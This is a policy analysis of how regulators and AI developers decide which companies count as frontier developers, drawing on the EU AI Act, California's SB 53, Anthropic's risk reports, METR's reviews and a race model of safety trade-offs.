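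The unit also lacks settled methods. *AI Act*, a European Parliament research note (Marcelin, 2025, updated October 2026), reports that the Commission hasn't yet asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards on general-purpose models. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

The Commission can get some expertise from outside. A pool of outside experts spent nine months developing ways to classify models, according to a summary by the Commission's research centre (JRC, 2025). The AI Office has also invited experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. But outside experts can only advise, and someone inside the Commission still has to judge the advice and defend the decision.

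A small regulator can apply a rebuttable presumption much more easily than it can rank every model. In most cases it only has to check a compute figure, and a developer that wants an exception has to assemble the evidence. The lack of staff matters more for models below the compute threshold, where the Commission has to find the danger and prove it. A regulator with 40 people will probably designate few of these models, so the EU's power to catch small dangerous models may be much weaker in practice than in law.

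### Political and arbitrary decisions

A body with the power to designate developers can also use it to punish one. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which shows how much a government can do to a single company. The models returned on July 1. The government later asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

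The action against Anthropic left the company without its best models for 19 days. An EU designation lasts much longer, since a developer must wait six months before it can request reassessment, but its immediate effect is much milder because the developer can keep selling its model while it meets the extra duties.

The June episode is therefore a stronger argument against unlimited discretion than against designation. The Commerce Department used a law with a different purpose instead of classifying Anthropic under a published definition of frontier status. A procedure with written criteria, reasons and deadlines would give a company more grounds to challenge a decision, as banks have found when contesting their own designations. But it wouldn't prevent a government from using export controls.

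The EU procedure also leaves officials considerable freedom. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law firm's analysis, treats the criteria for contesting a classification as discretionary. More detailed criteria would narrow that freedom, but the internal note that LexisNexis describes listed work on systemic-risk criteria among the items to set aside, possibly only for 2026.

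Political pressure can also make a regulator too reluctant to designate. The New York Times reported that the Commission's leaders hadn't decided whether to strengthen AI regulation, given the economic and geopolitical harm that acting alone might do. A deadline for decisions and a published list would help, because outsiders could see when the regulator had failed to act.

### Capture by the leading companies

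The developers that a body regulates may come to influence its decisions, and the largest have the most to offer it because they employ many of the experts and hold most of the data. People in this field also move between organisations. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly, but a regulator that hires from such a small group will struggle to avoid people with ties to the companies it oversees.

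Leading companies could gain from a wide definition as well as a narrow one. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it, while a company with $50 million spends 10%. The larger company might welcome a rule that covers both. However, Anthropic asks in its policy for smaller developers to be exempted, and all three chief executives would regulate only a small class of models. If a designating body kept to that, the established companies would pay most of the compliance costs.

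Leading developers could still gain by shaping the standards that newcomers must meet once they grow large enough. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei has also asked for an antitrust waiver to let companies coordinate on safety. Such a waiver could make a shared delay possible, but it would also let the leading companies agree on how fast they compete. A body that decides who takes part in this coordination should therefore be independent of the companies involved.

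### Dependence on what developers disclose

An outside body has an advantage over a developer only if it gets the information it needs. The European Commission can designate a model that nobody has notified it about if it "becomes aware" of the model, which is hard when the developer keeps both the model and its training compute secret. The New York Times reported that the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, whereas Stan describes a power to evaluate models before release. If the exemption is broad, the Commission may be unable to examine the internal models that make an outside comparison most useful. The Commission counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, such as use that is essential to a service for others, but a model that a company uses only for research might not count.

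Developers also produce much of the evidence when they contest their status. A developer that wants to look weaker could test its model with poor instructions or too little time to reason, then report the low scores accurately. The Commission can reverse its decision if it discovers that the information was substantially misleading, but it would need to run its own tests to find out.

For models below the line, the EU has a partial remedy that California lacks. Developers of general-purpose models must document training and testing and give the records to the AI Office on request, even if their models are too small for the systemic-risk category. The Commission could therefore ask for the records of any developer that seems to be just under 10^25. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless their model is in the systemic-risk category, so the Commission may lack the records it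 needs to decide whether the exemption applies. It can at least download and test those models.

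## Can a developer know where it stands?

A developer can usually test only its rivals' released models, so it will overstate its lead if it compares them with its own best internal model.

A developer that judges rivals by their released products can miss models that stay internal for weeks or are never released. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, its staff started using an early version on February 24, six weeks before the announcement on April 7. Even then, only selected partners could use it. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic didn't plan to release.

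### How release delays distort the comparison

Suppose companies A and B improve their models at the same steady pace, so that months of progress can measure the distance between any two models. B is one month ahead of A. B releases each model six months after finishing it, while A releases each of its models after two.

| Model | Months behind B's best internal model |
|---|---|
| B's best internal model | 0 |
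| A's best internal model | 1 |
| A's best released model | 3 |
| B's best released model | 6 |

A compares its internal model with B's product and concludes that it leads by five months, although it is actually one month behind. The error is exactly as long as B's release delay:

apparent lead = true lead + rival's release delay = −1 + 6 = 5 months

An outsider who compares only released models also gets the order wrong, and puts A three months ahead.

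A could correct for the delay if it knew how long B waits. If A knows only that the delay is between two and eight months, its true position is somewhere between three months ahead and three months behind. A's evidence can't show where in that range it stands, so a manager who wants A to be the leader will believe it is three months ahead, while one who fears hidden rivals will believe it is three months behind.

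Faster progress makes this worse. If B doubles its pace, a six-month delay hides as much progress as a year's delay did before. B may also get more out of a given model than its customers do, so A can underestimate B even when both use the same model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times more compute than the public does.

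### What public measures can show

Two public measures are especially useful for comparing developers. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score, so it can be used to compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

Time horizon estimates have wide error ranges. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about 11 times the bottom, or three and a half doublings. Even if time horizons double every three months, the interval covers more than ten months of progress. Two models that attempt the same tasks share some of this error, so their order is more certain than either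 figure. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities of public models are getting harder to measure.

Epoch AI has also estimated how far groups of developers lag behind the leaders. In October 2025, it put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, about three months behind the best models overall. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The two groups overlap heavily, since many leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the difference between three and seven months shows how much the answer depends on which models and years an analyst includes. Both estimates are about a year old and cover only released models.

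Measures like these are good enough for a coverage rule with a generous margin. A developer that is three months behind can be fairly confident that it falls within a one-year limit. But these measures can't reliably show which company is ahead when the leaders are only a few months apart and keep their best models internal.

### Anthropic's February report

The best-documented case of a developer misjudging its position concerns Anthropic's progress rather than its rank. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. Its models had already passed most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it.

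METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found serious problems with this survey. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who thought the chance was 1% gave the same answer as those who thought it was 49%. Employees learned from the title and introduction that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached the next safety level, and one heading asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". Five employees initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

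METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on these employees, but it read only summaries of the conversations. It also doubted that people can judge how much AI speeds up their work, because its own experiments with software developers had found such judgements unreliable.

The survey question was also the wrong one, or at least too narrow. Anthropic tried to rule out full automation, but METR pointed out that AI could dramatically speed up progress without it. For example, AI systems might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose only the overall direction.

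METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated an important field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Anthropic had reached the right conclusion on weak evidence, so a regulator that checked only the conclusion would have missed the problem.

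### A threshold that was hard to measure

Anthropic changed the wording of its research threshold twice in the following months. In April, it revised how it would decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, and in July it narrowed the threshold itself. Anthropic acknowledges in its list of changes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Under the July wording, Anthropic has to compare its current pace with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain, so the company would need an 81-fold gain in one year to double its pace.

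The result depends heavily on where the analyst thinks the faster trend began. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April, its version of the capabilities index had been rising by about 15 points a year. If the faster trend started with Opus 4.5, the new rate was 28.8 points a year, 1.86 times the old one. If it started one model later, with Opus 4.6, the new rate was 67.4 points a year, more than four times the old one. Anthropic attributed the gains to human research rather than AI, so it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

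### The August report and METR's November estimate

By August, Anthropic was reporting publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain and wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The company's central estimate was just under 2, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low.

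METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but suggested that calling Anthropic's figure of 1.97 "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The criticism is fair because, with so much uncertainty, 1.97 and 2.03 are practically the same result, but Anthropic's wording put the company on the safe side of its threshold.

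Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR then made its own estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no payment.

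| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall pace on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Growth of Anthropic's version of the capabilities index since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same measure under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same measure with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
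| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80%, a very uncertain guess |

These figures are only part of METR's evidence. METR's evaluators disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of what they had found most informative. They add that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

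People without inside access had done worse. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anyone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen the usual pace apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration became clear only after METR added internal models.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the public version and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also works out how much faster researchers would have to work. In Anthropic's example, progress has to rise from 9-fold to 81-fold a year. If compute still grows threefold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, or three years of normal improvement (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Researchers also need compute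 to test their ideas, so if compute and labour matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery without extra compute takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra allows for ideas becoming harder to find and estimates roughly 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty.

Anthropic's employees informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which by Cotra's calculation would be enough to double overall progress. But when Anthropic surveyed its staff earlier, in April, it found an average gain of about 4 times and estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, so 12 times would be far too small. The company and an informed outsider could therefore accept the same employee reports and disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

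On November 10, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that waiting for benchmarks to confirm a speed-up can delay a safety decision until it is too late to affect the research behind it. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz expected that a developer whose model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless would change the threshold or find a way to ignore the result. Anthropic did narrow its threshold in July, but in November it declared the narrower version met, although it could have pointed to the uncertainty and waited.

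### Misjudging a level and misjudging a rank

A developer can misjudge how dangerous its models are and still know how they rank against other companies' models. For example, if a test underestimates every company's models by the same amount, their order will still be correct. A developer can also measure its own models perfectly but get its rank wrong because it doesn't know about a rival's internal model. Anthropic's trouble judging how dangerous its own models are therefore doesn't prove that it misjudged its rank.

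Judging rank precisely would probably be very hard, because a company has to measure its own models, estimate its rivals' models and make sure that the two results are comparable. METR's estimates show how difficult the last step is. Including all developers' models lowered the estimated speed-up from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the second explanation is right, a ranking based on benchmarks will place Anthropic too low, even if every score is accurate.

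### The dispute over Mythos Preview

A developer can also disagree with outsiders about whether its model has triggered a duty, as happened with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's policy at the time required the company to publish a discussion of a new model's risks when it "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. The company also had to publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

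Anthropic published its discussion on April 7, 42 days after internal use began. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, argues that this was probably too late under the first rule. Some partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, had been using the model for several weeks by then. When Anthropic explained its decision-making in the system card, it also quoted the rule about releasing a more capable model, as though that rule applied.

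The best defence is that "publicly deploy" naturally means giving the general public access, which Anthropic had not done. One commenter argued this and suggested that the system card passage could have been left over from an earlier draft or an earlier plan for a full release. On this reading, Anthropic published its analysis before the first rule required it.

The defence is also reasonable for the 30-day rule. Anthropic judged the risk from a misaligned Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", and a small increase in a very low risk may not be significant. The 30 days also started only when Anthropic made its determination, so publication on April 7 was on time if Anthropic made it on or after March 8. The post does not resolve this question.

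The defence succeeds largely because the rules were vague. Anthropic had not defined public deployment, and it had set no deadline for deciding whether an internal model qualified. It also admitted that when it first deployed the model internally, it hadn't known how much risk the model posed. A company can meet a 30-day deadline and still report months late if it is slow to make the judgement that starts the 30 days. The July version of the policy still counts the 30 days from Anthropic's own determination.

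Other developers have had similar disputes. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a report on its safety tests about three weeks later. Critics accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, while Google treated the first release as experimental. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. These cases are less well documented than Anthropic's, partly because no outside evaluator has published a comparable review of the companies' internal evidence. They also concern what counts as a release or a dangerous ability, not which company was ahead.

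### Whether better information would make developers safer

Outside evaluators could give developers a better idea of their rank, but this would take a lot of work. METR's work at Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. A similar study of six developers would take about 165 person-weeks, which is more than three years of work for one person. Separate teams could work at the same time, but their results would still be up to eleven weeks old when they finished, and the lead they were trying to measure might be no longer than that. Anthropic's redactions suggest that developers would also resist sharing the results.

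More information about rivals could also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines this possibility with a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

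The model covers three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. Surprisingly, more information tends to increase the danger in this model.

The reason is clearest with two teams that each consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows either team's capability, both choose *s* = *μ*/2, up to a maximum of 1. If each knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/2. If both know both capabilities, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead, because with any more safety the other team could win by abandoning safety altogether. With a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses *s* = 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. With a lead of 0.8, the chance is 20%.

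Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the following chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | *μ* = 1 | *μ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

When *μ* is larger, skill matters more compared with cutting corners, so the race is safer in every row. Real developers already know something about their own capability, so the last two rows are the most relevant to them. Learning about the rival makes no difference on average when *μ* = 1 and raises the risk by about 8 percentage points when *μ* = 2.

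This result depends on how hostile the teams are. Suppose each team thinks a rival's safe victory is half as good as its own. The leader can then choose twice as much safety before the other team gains by undercutting it. If the leader does so and *μ* = 1, revealing everyone's capability lowers the average chance of disaster from 56% to 42%. Companies that compete for customers but would much prefer a rival's success to a catastrophe may be closer to this case than to the hostile one.

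The model also assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. Two equally capable teams that know they are equal will give up safety completely, since the smallest advantage decides the race. If luck adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to each team's score, the same two teams choose *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls from 100% to 50%. Luck matters a great deal in research, so the model's estimate of the danger of a known tie is probably too high.

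The teams in the model also can't make promises, and they learn only about each other's capabilities. A company that has promised to match careful rivals needs to know about their safeguards. It has a reason to wait if it learns that those safeguards are good, but a reason to hurry if it learns that a rival is equally capable. Evaluators who tell developers about each other's safeguards should therefore report relative capabilities only to a regulator.

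## Do developers gain by claiming or by denying frontier status?

A developer that knows roughly where it stands still has to decide what to tell other people. Claiming to be at the frontier appeals to customers, investors and job applicants, but it may also lead regulators to ask for reports and audits.

### What each answer brings

OpenAI uses the word "frontier" to sell its products. In its *Model release notes* for March 2026, it presented GPT-5.4 to customers as "a single frontier model". Being near the frontier also seems to help developers raise money and hire staff. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 of Anthropic's policy, expects that if one company paused alone, its rivals would probably find it easier to raise funds and recruit.

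Frontier status can also bring a company into government talks and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. This may partly explain why some smaller developers have written safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks. The twelve include Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere, which have no models on Sexton's list of seven frontier models. A framework lets these companies present themselves as peers of OpenAI and Google. They may also take the risks seriously, or may have been keeping a promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that companies that joined the Seoul commitments agreed to publish a framework.

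Denying frontier status mainly saves work and time. In California, a developer outside the law doesn't have to write a framework or finish reports before a release. Denying the status also avoids a share of the regulator's costs in New York from 2027 and yearly audits in Illinois from 2028.

A developer that emphasizes its model's abilities less may also face less political resistance. In June 2026, while US export controls applied to Anthropic's Mythos 5, OpenAI released an update to its cybersecurity model GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. Yet OpenAI met far less political resistance, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). Anthropic's louder warnings may explain some of the difference, but the evidence is weak. Similar scores on one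 benchmark don't establish that two models are equally dangerous, and Axios also mentions reports of personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration.

A company can try to benefit from both by claiming frontier status in its marketing and denying it in its compliance documents. It can do this without lying because "frontier" has no agreed meaning. Its sales team can use the word to mean "very good" while its lawyers use it to mean "trained with more than 10^26 operations".

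### GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1

On February 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, for GPT-4.5. In the section on dangerous capabilities, it wrote that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". But it had called GPT-4.5 its largest and most knowledgeable model in the introduction and described the model's training under the heading "Pushing the frontier of unsupervised learning".

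Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter article from the time of the launch, reports that the updated card linked from OpenAI's announcement no longer contained the sentence. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* page doesn't include it today either, and gives no reason for the change.

Whether the sentence was true depends on how "frontier" is defined. OpenAI explained that GPT-4.5 did worse than the company's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini on most of its tests for dangerous abilities. But Interconnects called GPT-4.5 a frontier model because it was the largest model the public had ever been able to try, and estimated that it took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations, a common outside estimate, GPT-4.5 took about 2 × 10^26, or twice the threshold that California adopted seven months later.

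OpenAI had little to gain from denying in February 2025 that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model. SB 53 was still only a bill, President Trump had revoked the executive order with the same compute threshold, and OpenAI published a full system card anyway. METR had access to an earlier version of the model for seven days, and the evaluation company Apollo Research tested it for scheming. OpenAI may only have wanted to explain that the model brought no new dangers. It had a clearer commercial reason to delete the denial, because customers might reasonably ask why a model that wasn't at the frontier cost $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o.

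The distinction affected what OpenAI published two months later, when it released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that when a reporter asked about this, a spokesperson cited the company's new Preparedness Framework and its July 2023 promise about models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". The framework concentrates on releases that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI hasn't already addressed.

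GPT-4.1 was stronger than the models on the market in July 2023, so OpenAI's answer holds only if "current" refers to the time of each release. That reading reduces the requirements for every company except the leader.

OpenAI's marketing gave a different impression of GPT-4.1. Neowin's headline, *OpenAI announces GPT-4.1, its "smartest model for complex tasks"*, repeats the company's description. OpenAI also advertised that paid graders preferred websites built by GPT-4.1 to those built by GPT-4o 80% of the time. Neowin reports that OpenAI planned to retire the GPT-4.5 preview by July. Developers who used GPT-4.5 would thus move from a model with a full safety report to one with none.

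The missing report probably did little direct harm. In *GPT-4.1 is a mini upgrade*, Mowshowitz (2025) judged that the model added very little risk to what was already available, but he disliked the precedent and would have accepted a single sentence confirming that it had passed OpenAI's usual tests. He added that a cheaper, faster model can create new risks by making some harmful uses practical. In more than 1,000 simulated conversations, the security company SplxAI found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as GPT-4o to wander off topic and allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI sells this kind of testing, and the result has little bearing on catastrophic risk because the test case was a financial advice chatbot.

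The saving didn't last long. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) reports that in May, after the criticism, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and published its safety scores on a new website. One score, which customers would have found useful in April, showed that the model was worse than o3 and GPT-4o mini at resisting advanced attempts to bypass its safeguards.

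### Who has accepted the status under SB 53

California has no public register of frontier developers, so the best public sign that a company considers itself a large frontier developer is that it has published a framework to comply with the state's law. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to do this, and GovAI notes that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. OpenAI's document covers the models that California and the EU define as frontier or systemic-risk models. Its older Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on the compute thresholds in those definitions, so the company now works with both a legal definition and its own.

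The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, criticises all five companies' frameworks for having "weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. Its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) records that all five had signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework before SB 53 took effect. They had already claimed frontier status in public, so denying it to California would have been awkward.

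A missing framework is much harder to interpret. Mistral and DeepSeek both have models on Sexton's list but aren't on METR's list of twelve, which dates from before February 2026. Either company may never have trained a model above 10^26 operations, may earn less than $500 million a year, or may have misjudged its position. The law doesn't require a company to explain why it thinks it is exempt. DeepSeek's absence is probably lawful, since Singer and Phillips-Robins cite its models as an example of what the law doesn't cover.

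Some companies openly admit that they are behind. On November 10, 2026, Elon Musk said that xAI's Grok 4.8, then unreleased, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times UK. He also predicted that Grok 5 would overtake it within two or three months, so investors heard a favorable forecast along with the admission. The remark doesn't change xAI's duties in California, because Grok-3 crossed the compute threshold in 2025 and the revenue of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, counts towards the $500 million revenue threshold. Under a commitment to delay that binds only the leading developer, xAI could have cited the same remark as a reason not to delay.

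### What a wrong answer costs

SB 53 sets no separate penalty for misjudging one's own status, but a large frontier developer can be fined for the consequences, such as failing to publish documents or report incidents. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue. Suppose a developer wrongly decides that the law doesn't apply and releases three models in a year. It would fail to produce one framework, three release reports and four quarterly summaries. If each missing document counts as one violation, the maximum fine is $8 million.

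The section applies only to large frontier developers. A developer with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue of $400 million must still publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents, but this section sets no fine for failing to do so.

The state may also struggle to notice when a developer gets its frontier status wrong. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises the law for asking companies to disclose their plans without verifying that they follow them. Employees are probably the best source of this information. The law protects those who report violations and requires large frontier developers to set up an anonymous internal channel, as *California's SB 53* (National Law Review, 2026) explains. But a company that thinks it is exempt has no reason to set one up.

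A simple model shows when denial would pay. Let *S* be what a company saves by denying its status, *p* the chance that someone finds out, *F* the fine and *R* the cost of its damaged reputation. On money alone, the company gains by denying if

*S* > *p* × (*F* + *R*).

The table applies this to two companies that each earn more than $500 million a year. All the numbers are invented except the fine, which is California's maximum for eight missing documents.

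| | Just above the threshold | Far above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.03 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Saving from denial (*S*) | $4 million | $20 million |
| Chance of detection (*p*) | 10% | 90% |
| Fine (*F*) | $8 million | $8 million |
| Lost reputation (*R*) | $20 million | $2 billion |
| Expected cost, *p* × (*F* + *R*) | $2.8 million | About $1.8 billion |
| Cheaper choice | Deny | Comply |

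The chances of detection differ because outsiders can only estimate compute. If their estimates are typically off by a factor of about two, they can't tell whether the smaller model is above the threshold, but they can be fairly confident about the larger one. The smaller company could also blame a counting error, which would limit the damage to its reputation.

The fine matters very little to the larger company. Without any loss of reputation, its expected cost would be $7.2 million (90% of $8 million), and it would gain by denying frontier status. For the smaller company, whether denial is worthwhile depends on the size of the fine. An earlier version of SB 53 set a maximum fine of $10 million per violation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. With fines at that level, the smaller company's expected cost would be $10 million (10% of the sum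 of $80 million and $20 million), and it would do better to comply.

Companies have less reason to lie about their status when compliance costs little, even if there is no fine. If a basic report costs $100,000 and a company caught lying would lose $5 million in reputation, a 10% chance of detection makes the expected loss from lying $500,000, so compliance is the better choice. A company near the threshold can also avoid the duty lawfully by training its model slightly less, much as some banks limit their growth to stay below a regulatory threshold.

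The model leaves out honesty, which matters to many people who would have to sign or defend a false answer. It also treats the chance of detection as fixed, although a company that advertises its AI model as the best in the world gives people a reason to ask why it hasn't published a framework.

### When a declaration would stop the company

Compliance costs are small compared with the cost of a pause. Suppose the larger company in the table had promised to stop training once its model crossed a capability threshold, and that stopping would cost it $5 billion. The company would then gain by denying that the model had crossed the threshold, even with a 90% chance of detection, because it would save $5 billion against an expected loss of $1.8 billion. The real chance of detection would probably be lower, since a dangerous ability is harder for outsiders to verify than a large amount of compute.

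Karnofsky describes a similar pressure inside Anthropic under its old policy. The next thresholds, for biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research, required security that could resist theft by state-backed attackers. He saw no realistic way to achieve this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something else that would slow the company about as much. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would cross those thresholds within two years.

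Everyone involved therefore knew that declaring a threshold crossed could badly damage the company, and Karnofsky thought a lone pause would do the public little good. He recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is defending a change he had pushed for, so his account isn't neutral, but insiders rarely admit to this kind of pressure.

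Anthropic had behaved differently when the required safeguards were feasible, accepting stricter duties while it was still unsure of the risk. In May 2025, it switched on stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The protections took a lot of work across many teams, but the company could build them and keep selling its models.

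Under version 3 of the policy, Anthropic's Risk Reports only have to describe the level of risk, whatever it is. Under the old policy, the company had to argue that it had met a standard or face a pause. Karnofsky expects this change to make honesty easier. GovAI adds that the old exception for careless competitors would also have tempted Anthropic to understate its risk, because to keep going it would have had to argue that its own models added little risk, even if they added a lot.

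Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its research threshold fits Karnofsky's prediction, because the company made it while the evidence was still uncertain. But the announcement appeared in a securities filing, and a company preparing to sell shares has legal and commercial reasons to tell investors about such things. It may also want them to know how fast it is improving.

The change reduced Anthropic's incentive to hide a dangerous ability, but only by removing much of the consequence of finding one. GovAI worries that the company is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, although it doubts that Anthropic would have paused under the old policy. Anthropic also still has some incentive to understate what a model can do, since both of its conditional promises to delay apply only if it concludes that the model is highly capable. The protections of May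 2025 suggest a better approach, in which crossing a threshold brings demanding duties that a company can meet without pausing.

### How often large developers give false answers

There is a good case that large developers rarely lie about facts such as training compute. According to Transformer, it is hard to imagine a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lying to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. The invented numbers for the larger company also support this conclusion.

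Developers also sometimes accept more duties than the evidence requires. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but couldn't rule it out. Anthropic did the same in May 2025. Some denials are accurate. Anthropic told Interconnects in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate that its training compute was much lower than 10^26 operations.

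The documented disputes are mostly about what words mean. OpenAI released benchmark results that put GPT-5.3-Codex ahead of competitors in coding, but argued that the model wasn't independent enough to need certain safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company conceded it had no definitive test for this independence and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the framework's wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

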